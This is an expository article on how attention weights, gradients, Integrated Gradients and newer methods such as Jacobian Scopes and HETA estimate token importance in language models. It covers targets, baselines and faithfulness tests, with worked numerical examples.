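# Attention and Gradient Methods for Estimating Token Importance in Language Models

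## What a token importance score is

A token importance score is a number that expresses how much one piece of the input text contributed to a language model's output. These scores, also called attributions, are usually shown as a heat map, with stronger shading on words that score higher. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives some typical uses. Someone who finds an invented fact in a machine-written summary wants to know whether it came from the source document or from the words the model had already written. Someone auditing a harmful answer wants to find the part of the prompt that triggered it. The scores come mainly from the model's attention weights, which it computes as it runs, and its gradients, which require extra computation.

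### From a prompt to the next token

Take the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."*, to which a model answers *Le chien est noir.* The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers that stands for the token inside the network. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, all built alike. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) writes layer $l$ as

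$$X_{\text{mid}} = X^{(l-1)} + \text{Attention}(X^{(l-1)}), \qquad X^{(l)} = X_{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(X_{\text{mid}}).$$

The plus signs are the residual connections, which add each block's output to its input. The final vector at any position is therefore the token's original embedding plus everything the blocks added. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this sum to split a prediction into parts, one per input token.

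An attention block contains several heads working side by side. Each head turns the vector at every position into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and then computes, for position $i$,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share with which position $i$ reads position $j$. The weights for one position lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and they reach only backward in the text. The value vector $v_j$ is the content that the head takes from token $j$.

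After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks a token, which completes one decoding step. The model then appends the new token to the text and repeats the process. Assuming one token per word, the first step takes the prompt as input and produces "Le", and the fourth takes the prompt plus "Le chien est" and produces "noir". The full input at a given step is called the prefix. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change between steps, so the model stores them in a key-value cache and computes new ones only for the latest token.

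### One target, one score per token

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey, define an explanation of this kind as a map

$$E(x, c): I^d \to \mathbb{R}^d .$$

A token importance method takes an input $x$ of $d$ tokens and a class $c$ to be explained, and returns $d$ scores, one per token. In a language model, the class is a vocabulary token such as "noir", and the target, the single number that the scores explain, is usually that token's logit or log-probability. Madsen and colleagues stress that each calculation covers one class at one time step. For a generated sequence, an analyst has to repeat it at every step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) likewise describes generation as a series of classifications over the vocabulary, each with its own score vector and an input one token longer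 than the last.

Scoring a longer answer takes more computation because each answer token is a separate target. For an answer of $T$ tokens to a prompt of $P$ tokens, scoring every prefix token for each target produces $PT + T(T-1)/2$ scores. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500 give 624,750. Storing these scores takes little memory, but a gradient method needs a backward pass for each target, which carries derivatives from the target back through the network to the input. The key-value cache, which speeds up ordinary generation, does not hold most of the intermediate values that a backward pass requires. $T$ is larger still for models that write long stretches of reasoning before they answer.

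An analyst can avoid the repetition by treating the whole answer as one target, since the log-probabilities of its tokens add up to the log-probability of the answer. Each prompt token then gets a single score, which doesn't separate its importance for "chien" from its importance for "noir".

Even for a single token, the choice of target affects the result, so a heat map is hard to interpret if its target is not stated. Nguyen scored prompt tokens on 120 short questions with a mixture-of-experts model (one that routes each token through a few of many sub-networks), changing only whether the target was the chosen token's logit, log-probability or probability. The rank correlations between the resulting orderings ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. The orderings differ partly because the logit depends on the chosen token alone, while the log-probability also depends on its competitors. A word that raises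 the logits of "noir" and "blanc" equally can have a large effect on the logit of "noir" but little on its log-probability. Log-probability and probability gave different orderings because Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path of inputs. At any one input, the gradients of these two targets differ by the same factor for every token, which cannot reorder them, but that factor is the probability, which changes along the path. These results come from one method and mainly one model, so the exact correlations may not carry over.

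The analyst must also decide which tokens may receive a score. When the model produces "noir", the reader sees the earlier words "Le chien est" as output, but the model takes them as input, and they help predict that an adjective comes next. In Nguyen's experiment, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute score, the question received 25%, and the formatting tokens of the chat template received 36%. Concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered would be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. To find which word of the English sentence accounts for "noir", the analyst should hold the generated words fixed and score only the prompt. Doing so changed the order of the prompt tokens as well as their totals, and on average only 56% of the top five stayed the same.

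### Sensitivity, share and removal

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) divides scoring methods into those that use gradients and those that perturb the input and observe the output. The meaning of a score matters more to its reader than the method behind it, and "importance" can mean at least three things.

It can mean sensitivity: how fast the target moves when a token's embedding changes by a tiny amount. A plain gradient measures this. It can also mean a share of the target's value. Here the analyst picks a baseline, an uninformative input such as a row of padding tokens, and divides the difference between the target at the real input and the target at the baseline among the tokens. Scores that add up exactly to that difference satisfy completeness. Or importance can mean the effect of removal, which is how far the target falls when the token is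 gone. *AttriBoT* (2024) writes this last quantity, the leave-one-out score, for a response $R$ to a question $Q$ with a context $C$ made up of sources $s_i$:

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}) .$$

It takes one run of the model on the full context and one more for each source removed.

Sensitivity can rank inputs differently from the other scores even in a simple linear case. Let the target be $2a + b$, with $a = 1$, $b = 5$ and a baseline of zero. The sensitivities to $a$ and $b$ are 2 and 1, so $a$ looks more important. Their shares of the target are 2 and 5, and removing each input lowers the target by the same amount as its share, so $b$ looks more important on both of these scores. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also found this difference in a small regression experiment, where plain gradients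 gave three inputs with linear effects a score of about one, regardless of what those inputs contributed to the particular prediction. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) concludes that sensitivity is suited to finding tiny changes that break a model's output, but that an explanation usually requires the effect of a feature relative to a baseline.

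Share and removal agree in that example because the function is linear. They come apart when clues are redundant. Consider the prompt *Rex is a black dog. His coat is black. What colour is Rex?* and suppose that either mention of "black" is enough to make the model fully confident. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, analyse a small network with this structure. Write $i_1$ and $i_2$ for the two clues, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent; the network computes

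$$y = \min(i_1 + i_2,\ 1) .$$

With both clues present, $y$ is 1. Their sum is already above the ceiling, so a tiny change in either clue doesn't change $y$, and both gradients are zero. Removing either clue alone leaves $y$ at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are also zero. But removing both would lower $y$ to 0, so together the clues account for the full point. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline and gives each clue one half.

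Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, criticize leave-one-out scores for the same reason and compare them with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The Shapley value averages what each token adds over every order in which the tokens could be added. When either of two clues is enough alone, the one added first gets full credit and the other gets none, so each averages one half. Exact calculation requires evaluating $2^n$ subsets for $n$ tokens, which is infeasible for any prompt of ordinary length.

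The zeros are all correct, since a small change to one clue has no effect and removing one leaves the answer unchanged. It would be a mistake to conclude from them that the model did not use these words. The halves also depend on convention, because the equal split comes from the rule that interchangeable inputs should get equal credit, rather than from the network itself. A different baseline would also change the total being divided.

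*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that simultaneous redundant causes are rare in everyday life but very common in neural networks, where some components take over when an experimenter disables others. An experimenter who disables only one component at a time will never find the backup. Any procedure that intervenes on only one of several sufficient causes has the same limitation, including deleting a single word from a prompt.

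Attention weights by themselves fit none of the three meanings. They add up to 1, but they divide only one position's attention within one head. Their formula also contains no target, so at a given step the weights are the same whether the analyst wants to explain the logit of "noir" or that of "blanc". Treating them as importance scores requires assuming that the tokens to which a head gives high weight are the ones that affected the output.

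### Faithfulness and the deletion test

A heat map can look sensible and still misrepresent the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they could trust the model when the map looked sensible, but none of the maps would accurately show what the model used.

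They argue that human judgement therefore has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Comparing the scores with words that human annotators marked as evidence does not help either, because a model may reach the right answer from the wrong words, and faithful scores would then disagree with the annotators. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark built on such annotations, agree that matching the annotations shows plausibility but not whether the model relied on those words.

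The usual alternative is a deletion test. The tester removes or masks the highest-scored tokens, runs the model again and measures how far its output changes. In the version that DeYoung and colleagues use, if $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ on input $x$, and $r$ is the set of highlighted tokens, the result is

$$m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j .$$

A large drop in the prediction's score after deleting the highlighted tokens indicates that they influenced the prediction. For a generated answer, Nguyen adds that the tester should re-score the original answer after the deletion instead of letting the model write a new one, because the original is the answer being explained.

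The prompt about Rex shows that even a sound method can do poorly on the basic deletion test when the text is redundant. If a method gives half the credit to each mention of "black", both rank among the top tokens, the tester deletes both, and the probability of "black" falls sharply. A method that credits only the first mention does badly, even if the model did draw on that mention, because the answer survives the deletion. Leave-one-out scores also do badly, even though they too are computed by removing tokens, because both mentions score zero and rank last. Jacovi and Goldberg trace tests of this sort to the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently, which they report without endorsing. Later researchers have refined the deletion test.

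Two surveys show how the field's view of these scores changed. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) groups attention maps and gradient-based saliency under visualization, along with pictures of individual neurons. Its example of an attention map comes from a translation model and shows which English words each French word attended to, including the reversed word order of "European Economic Area". The survey describes evaluating such pictures as difficult and "often limited to qualitative examples". The exceptions it lists are studies in which people rated the visualizations, and those ratings measure plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions. Researchers were already erasing words and recording the change in the output, but the survey puts these experiments in a separate section of miscellaneous methods. It describes explaining individual predictions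 as under-explored.

In 2021, Madsen and colleagues gave input scores their own chapter and examined how each method's inventors had validated it. They class gradients as post-hoc, meaning that anyone can apply them to a finished model, and attention as intrinsic, meaning that the model's architecture supplies the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against treating the second label as a recommendation, since a claim that a mechanism is inherently interpretable needs checking like any other. Madsen and colleagues note that published studies of attention had reached contradictory conclusions, and they report little consensus about which methods are faithful or even how to measure faithfulness.

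Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that a strictly faithful method would ever be found and proposed grading faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. Researchers have not agreed on a scale for doing so. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they still rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

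## Gradients as importance scores

Gradient scores are based on how sensitive the target is to each token's embedding. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this idea to image classifiers. It took the gradient of a class's score with respect to the pixels and drew it as a saliency map, which highlights the areas of an image that matter for that class. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to text, using word embeddings instead of pixels. According to *Investigating how well contextual features are captured by bi-directional recurrent neural network* (2017), it tried the method on sentiment classifiers and on a network trained to reproduce its input sentence.

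### From a backward pass to one number per token

At the fourth decoding step of the translation example, the model produces "noir", and the target $f$ is that token's logit. The analyst runs the model forward on the prefix, keeping the intermediate values, then runs a backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the logit down to the embeddings. At the top of the network, only the vector at the final position feeds into the logit, so the gradient at every other position is zero. The attention blocks carry the gradient to earlier positions. Since a head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, the gradient at that output is multiplied by the attention weight $a_{ij}$ when it reaches the value vector $v_j$. Some gradient also reaches token $j$ through its key, because the key affects the attention weights. Because the target is a single number, one backward pass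 yields a vector $g_i = \partial f / \partial e_i$ for every input position, with the same dimension as the embedding $e_i$.

*Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP* (2018) plots gradients of this kind directly, with a separate cell for each embedding dimension of each word. That gives thousands of cells per token in a large model, so the analyst usually reduces each vector to one number. Both common ways of doing so follow from the first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the model as linear near the actual input:

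$$f(e_1 + \delta_1, \dots, e_n + \delta_n) \approx f(e_1, \dots, e_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \cdot \delta_i .$$

Suppose first that the embedding of token $i$ may move in any direction, but only by a small distance $\varepsilon$. The product $g_i \cdot \delta_i$ is largest when the move points along the gradient, and it then equals $\varepsilon \lVert g_i \rVert_2$. Dropping the constant $\varepsilon$ gives the gradient norm,

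$$\text{score}_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k g_{ik}^2} .$$

Madsen and colleagues also allow the sum or the maximum of the entries' absolute values, which correspond to other ways of limiting the size of the move.

Now suppose that the embedding moves all the way to zero, so that $\delta_i = -e_i$. The approximation predicts that the target falls by

$$\text{score}_i = g_i \cdot e_i = \sum_k g_{ik}\, e_{ik} ,$$

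which is gradient × input. It estimates the effect of removal, if replacing a token with a vector of zeros counts as removing it, and it does so for every token at once without running the model again. A positive score means that the token supports the target, and a negative score means that it holds the target down.

The two scores can rank the same tokens in opposite orders, as in this example with embeddings of only two dimensions:

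| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | −0.5 |
| B | (0.1, 0.1) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.4 |

B matters four times as much as A by gradient norm. A scores slightly higher by the size of gradient × input, because its embedding is about sixteen times as long, so setting it to zero is a much larger change. A's gradient × input score is negative, so the linear estimate is that setting its embedding to zero would raise the target by 0.5.

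A gradient norm can't show whether a token raises or lowers a prediction. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a film review, "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". A norm could shade "handsome" and "unfulfilling" equally darkly, even though they push the predicted sentiment in opposite directions. However, Madsen and colleagues also report the objection that gradient × input may be less faithful because it multiplies by input values, which do not belong to the model. The Taylor derivation partly answers this objection, since a rate of change has to be multiplied by a distance to give an effect. But the distance to zero is only relevant if zero is a sensible stand-in for a missing word.

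Papers also use the name "input × gradient" for different formulas. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) multiplies the embedding and the gradient entry by entry and then takes the norm of the result, which gives 1.12 and 0.28 for the tokens above, both positive. Anyone comparing published results needs to check which formula each paper used.

### What changes with the target

A log-probability depends on the competing tokens as well as the chosen one, and its gradient shows how. Write $z_v$ for the logit of vocabulary token $v$, $p_v$ for its probability and $c$ for the chosen token. The gradient of the log-probability is then

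$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v = (1 - p_c)\left(\nabla z_c - \sum_{v \neq c} \frac{p_v}{1 - p_c}\, \nabla z_v\right).$$

The second form shows that the log-probability compares the chosen token with a weighted average of its competitors. The factor $1 - p_c$ is the same for every input token, so it changes the size of the scores but not their order. Each score is one hundredth of the comparison in brackets if the model gives "noir" a probability of 0.99, and half of it if the model gives "Le" a probability of 0.5. Colouring both decoding steps on one scale therefore produces a pale map wherever the model was confident.

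The average over competitors may still be too broad. Someone who wants to know why the model wrote "noir" and not "blanc" can use the difference between their logits, $z_{\text{noir}} - z_{\text{blanc}}$, as the target. Yin and Neubig proposed such contrastive explanations for language models in 2022. Suppose gradient × input gives the word "French" a score of 3 for the logit of "noir" and also 3 for that of "blanc", while "black" gets 2 and −1. "French" then scores higher than "black" for "noir" alone, but for the difference "French" gets 0 and "black" gets 3, which fits the question much better. The scores can be subtracted because gradient × input is linear in the target. With gradient norms, the analyst has to subtract the gradient vectors before taking the norm.

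A contrastive target also gives the same result with logits as with log-probabilities, since the softmax denominator cancels and $\log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b$. However, the analyst must choose the alternative token, and this choice affects the scores. The colour word should score highest when the alternative is "blanc", but it should hardly count when the alternative is "noire", the feminine form, because the answer then depends on the gender of "chien".

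The target can also be longer than one token. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient × input to the summed log-probability of each answer option, scoring every token of the question for each option. It covered 1,200 multiple-choice questions and 239 open models, and used gradient × input partly because the method needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample. Since models tokenize text differently, it spread each token's score evenly over its characters and added the results up into words. It then compressed the scores into a short fingerprint of each model. A classifier that used the fingerprints to judge whether two models had a documented relationship was right 86.7% of the time, against 81.5% for the best competing method, although the competitor had a slightly higher area under the ROC curve. The scores evidently carry some stable information about a model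 as a whole, but the experiment did not test whether any single heat map is faithful.

### Where the linear estimate fails

For a linear model the gradient is simply the list of weights, and nobody disputes that it explains the output. Language models are far from linear. Take $f(e) = e^2$ at $e = 3$. The gradient is 6, so gradient × input predicts a fall of 18 when $e$ goes to zero, but the true fall is 9. The missing piece is the curvature, which the approximation leaves out. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, write the error for a change $\Delta$ as

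$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\Delta^{\top} H \Delta\right| ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at some point between the two inputs. With constant curvature, a move twice as long gives an error four times as large. Moving a whole embedding to zero is a long move. The gradient can even be zero, as with the two redundant clues about Rex, which is the problem Integrated Gradients was designed to solve.

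Two of the researchers who brought gradient scores to text soon questioned the method. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) called the linearity behind it an "overly strong assumption" and instead measured the effect of erasing parts of the input.

Gradient scores are harder to interpret for text than for images because a point near the embedding of "black" is usually not the embedding of any word, whereas a slightly brighter pixel is still a pixel. The gradient norm gives the effect of a small move in the steepest direction, and there may be no token in that direction. Gradient × input uses the zero vector, which normally isn't a token's embedding either. The same gradient can instead be used to estimate the effect of replacing one word with another. If the replacement word has embedding $e_i'$, the predicted change is $g_i \cdot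 (e_i' - e_i)$. HotFlip, a method for finding word changes that fool a classifier, uses an estimate of this kind. Both inputs are then real text, but their embeddings are far apart, so the estimate depends heavily on the model being close to linear between them.

Gradients can also be noisy. Consider $f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$, which stays within 0.01 of the line $y = x$. Its gradient is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. These derivatives are correct, but they are poor guides to how $f$ changes over larger distances. If a network behaves like this in some directions, two nearly identical inputs can get very different heat maps.

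SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed for image models in 2017, averages the gradient over many slightly perturbed copies of the input:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_{e_i} f(e + \xi_k), \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) .$$

Words are discrete, so for text the noise has to be added to the embeddings. In the wavy example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 brings the average gradient very close to 1, the slope of the underlying line. The analyst must average the gradient vectors before taking a norm, since averaging norms would leave the oscillations in. SmoothGrad needs $N$ forward and backward passes instead of one, and the analyst must also choose the noise level $\sigma$. Too little noise doesn't fix the problem, while too much produces embeddings unlike any the model was trained on. SmoothGrad also changes the meaning of the score, which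 becomes the average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the input. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Pramanik and colleagues included SmoothGrad in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether it helps with language models.

### Scoring the whole prediction

A translation often has several acceptable next words, and the gradient for any one of them may give a poor picture of what guided the model. Jacobian Scopes, the method of Liu and colleagues, lets the analyst explain other properties of the prediction for the price of one backward pass. Let $y$ be the final hidden vector at the last position and $J_t = \partial y / \partial e_t$ the matrix of its derivatives with respect to token $t$. Computing $J_t$ in full would take as many backward passes as $y$ has entries. Liu and colleagues instead choose one direction $v$ and compute only

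$$\text{influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2 ,$$

which is the gradient norm for the target $v^{\top} y$.

If $v$ is the row of the output matrix $W$ for a chosen word, the target is that word's logit. This version, called Semantic Scope, is the same as the plain gradient norm. In one example on a small LLaMA model, it traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South".

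Fisher Scope covers the full distribution over the vocabulary. An obvious target would be the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the original prediction and the prediction after a small change to a token. But the divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can only go up from there, so its gradient at the actual input is always zero. Its second-order behaviour depends on the Fisher information matrix,

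$$F = W^{\top}\left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}\right) W ,$$

which the analyst can compute from the output probabilities $p$. Fisher Scope takes as $v$ the leading eigenvector of $F$, the direction in which a small move of $y$ changes the distribution most. A special case shows what this means. If only two words have any appreciable probability, the leading eigenvector points along the difference between their rows in $W$, and Fisher Scope reduces to the gradient norm of the contrastive target from above. With more candidates, it picks out the main axis along which they compete.

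In a translation from Dante, the model assigned nearly all the probability to "world" as the translation of "mondo", and the influence was concentrated on "mondo". For a phrase with no word-for-word English equivalent, the model divided the probability among several phrasings, and the influence was spread over the source phrase.

Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence. The logits are $Wy$, so lengthening $y$ without changing its direction scales them all by the same factor and sharpens the distribution. The target is therefore the length $\lVert y \rVert_2$, and $v$ is the direction of $y$. Liu and colleagues recommend this version for number series, where the predicted distribution is typically bell-shaped over neighbouring values. When a model continued a chaotic series, the high scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one.

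Liu and colleagues tested their method on six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a set of stories whose last word depends on distant context, and 1,000 German–English translations. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and combined the drops in the correct word's log-probability into one figure. On LAMBADA with the larger Qwen model, this figure was 0.29 for random deletion, 1.39 for their version of input × gradient, 1.34 for Semantic Scope, 1.41 for Fisher Scope and 1.55 for Temperature Scope.

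They report that the Scopes significantly beat the established methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. That count compares the best of three Scopes with the better of two established methods, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients. The best methods were chosen using the same results, which favours the Scopes because there are more of them. But Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both established methods in 11 of the 12 combinations, so the advantage doesn't come only from this selection. The advantage is small, though, at 0.02 to 0.11 on scores between roughly 0.8 and 1.8. The exception was translation with the larger Gemma model, where Integrated Gradients scored 1.34 and Fisher Scope 1.20. When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, this exception disappeared and a Scope came first or tied for first in every combination, although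 the methods were almost indistinguishable on the smaller Gemma model.

Their results also compare the gradient norm (Semantic Scope) with the norm of input × gradient. Each did better in six of the twelve combinations. The gradient norm always did better on LLaMA and always did worse on Qwen, so neither reduction is a safe default across models. They did not test the signed dot product.

Fisher and Temperature Scopes did surprisingly well, given that the test measures the correct word's log-probability and neither method uses that word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely words depend on most. This makes the two methods attractive for open-ended text, but they can't explain why the model preferred "noir" to "blanc" because they give the same map for both. All three Scopes also lose the sign of each token's effect.

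Computing the gradients adds little time. On one graphics card, the backward pass for a translation example took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 for the forward pass, because Liu and colleagues switched off the gradients for the model's weights. Fisher Scope also requires computing the eigenvector, but this takes no further passes through the network. Using 256 eigenvectors instead of one took 256 backward passes and improved the scores only marginally.

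### Adding curvature and masking

HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, takes on the linearity assumption itself. Its score for token $i$ at target position $T$ is

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i) .$$

$S_i$ measures curvature, the size of the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. The full Hessian is too large to store, so the method estimates this size by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which needs only extra backward computation. $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the predictions before and after masking the token. $M_i$ is a gate computed by tracing attention through the layers to the target position, weighted by the size of the value vectors. The gates add up to 1. Pramanik and colleagues set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

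The formula has no first-order gradient in it, so a token with a purely linear effect on the log-probability, which has no curvature, scores only through masking. $S_i$ also doesn't supply the correction needed in the $e^2$ example, because it measures the curvature but not the length of the move. In that example it would be 2 whatever the value of $e$. Pramanik and colleagues justify the curvature term by pointing to units that have gone flat, where the gradient vanishes, but in their examples the second derivative vanishes too. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, so both derivatives are zero there. For their smooth example, $\log(1 + e^z)$ with $z$ far below zero, both are about $e^z$, which is close to zero. In such cases only the masking term could reflect the token's influence.

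Their ablations support this reading. On a deletion test averaged over four models, the full method scored 0.63. The score fell to 0.53 without curvature, 0.49 without masking and 0.45 without the gate, so curvature helped, but less than the other two parts.

Like Liu and colleagues, Pramanik and colleagues evaluated their own method. They compared HETA with plain token gradients in an intervention test, replacing the internal contributions of highly ranked tokens with those from a reference run and measuring how far the correct token's log-probability fell. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the correlation between a token's rank and this fall was 0.78 for HETA and 0.41 for gradients. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.40.

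The size of HETA's lead over other methods depends heavily on the metric. On a dataset of long-range word associations with GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 and the next best method 2.05 on Soft-NC, which perturbs the input according to the importance scores and measures the shift in the output. On an ordinary deletion test with the same model and data, HETA scored 0.60, an earlier method called GiLOT 0.59 and Integrated Gradients 0.52. The deletion test is the safer guide to what a user would gain. Another of the paper's main results is HETA's score of 4.25 to 5.10 on a metric that subtracts the score mass on irrelevant text from the mass on relevant text. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines the masses as adding up to 1, so the metric can't exceed 1.

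The runtimes raise similar questions. Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA takes about 1.4 times as long as methods based on gradients or perturbation alone. But for 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens on GPT-J, they report 455 seconds for full HETA and 240 seconds for a version with squared gradients in place of the Hessian, a ratio of 1.9. They give the same 455 seconds for prompts of 1,024 tokens. As they describe it, the masking term requires a run of the model for every input token. For 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens, that is roughly $3 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, at least ten times what the A100 they used can perform in 455 seconds, even if the key-value cache halves the work. The timed runs presumably masked far fewer tokens or left this step out, so anyone who follows the published formula should expect a much longer runtime.

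## Integrated gradients and the choice of a baseline

Gradients stop working as importance scores once the model's output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU unit:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. It rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, and since there is only one input, that input must account for the whole rise. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, and so is gradient × input. This is saturation, the same problem that gave both mentions of "black" in the prompt about Rex a gradient of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues' method, Integrated Gradients, also uses the gradients at points between the baseline and the input, including points where the output is still rising.

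### Adding up gradients along a path

Let $e$ be the embeddings of the real input and $e'$ those of the baseline. The method moves all tokens together along a straight line from $e'$ to $e$, averages the gradient over the line, and multiplies each token's average by the distance that the token travelled:

$$\text{score}_i = (e_i - e_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(e' + \alpha (e - e')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

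In the one-input example, the line is $x = 2\alpha$. The function's slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

For a real network nobody can solve the integral on paper, so the analyst replaces it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{score}_i \approx (e_i - e_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_i} f\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m} (e - e')\big) .$$

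With $m = 5$ the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Only the first two have a slope of 1, so the average slope is 0.4 and the score is 0.8. The scores should add up to $f(2) - f(0) = 1$, which takes only two runs of the model to compute. The shortfall of 0.2 shows that five points are too few. With 101 points the score is 0.99. With a single point and a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to gradient × input.

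Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. They advise checking the total every time and adding points if it is off. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Individual scores can still be wrong when the total is correct, because a score that is too high for one token can offset a score that is too low for another.

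Integrated Gradients also fixes two failures described earlier. For $f(e) = e^2$ at $e = 3$, gradient × input predicted a fall of 18, but Integrated Gradients gives the true value, 9. In the Rex example, $y = \min(i_1 + i_2, 1)$, both clues have a slope of 1 until they reach one half and 0 after that, so each scores 0.5.

### What completeness guarantees

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted deletion tests. If a score drops after someone alters the input, the cause may be a good explanation, but it may also be that the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. They therefore listed properties that any method should have, among them these:

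- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Sensitivity (b): a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets a score of zero.
- Completeness: the scores add up to $f(e) - f(e')$.

Completeness takes only a few lines to prove. Let $g(\alpha) = f(e' + \alpha(e - e'))$ be the target along the line. By the chain rule,

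$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (e_i - e_i') \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big) .$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(e) - f(e')$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores, so the two are equal. Isolated kinks, such as the one at $x = 1$ above, do not affect this result. Sensitivity (a) follows because if only one feature differs from the baseline, the others do not change along the path and score zero, so that feature's score equals the whole difference.

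According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), completeness lets a reader interpret each score as a contribution to part of the change in output. But completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. The Shapley value gives each one half. A path that first raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$ to 3 gives the whole score to $x_2$, because the minimum stays at 0 until $x_2$ increases. In all three cases the scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring the Integrated Gradients answer to the Shapley one seems "somewhat subjective".

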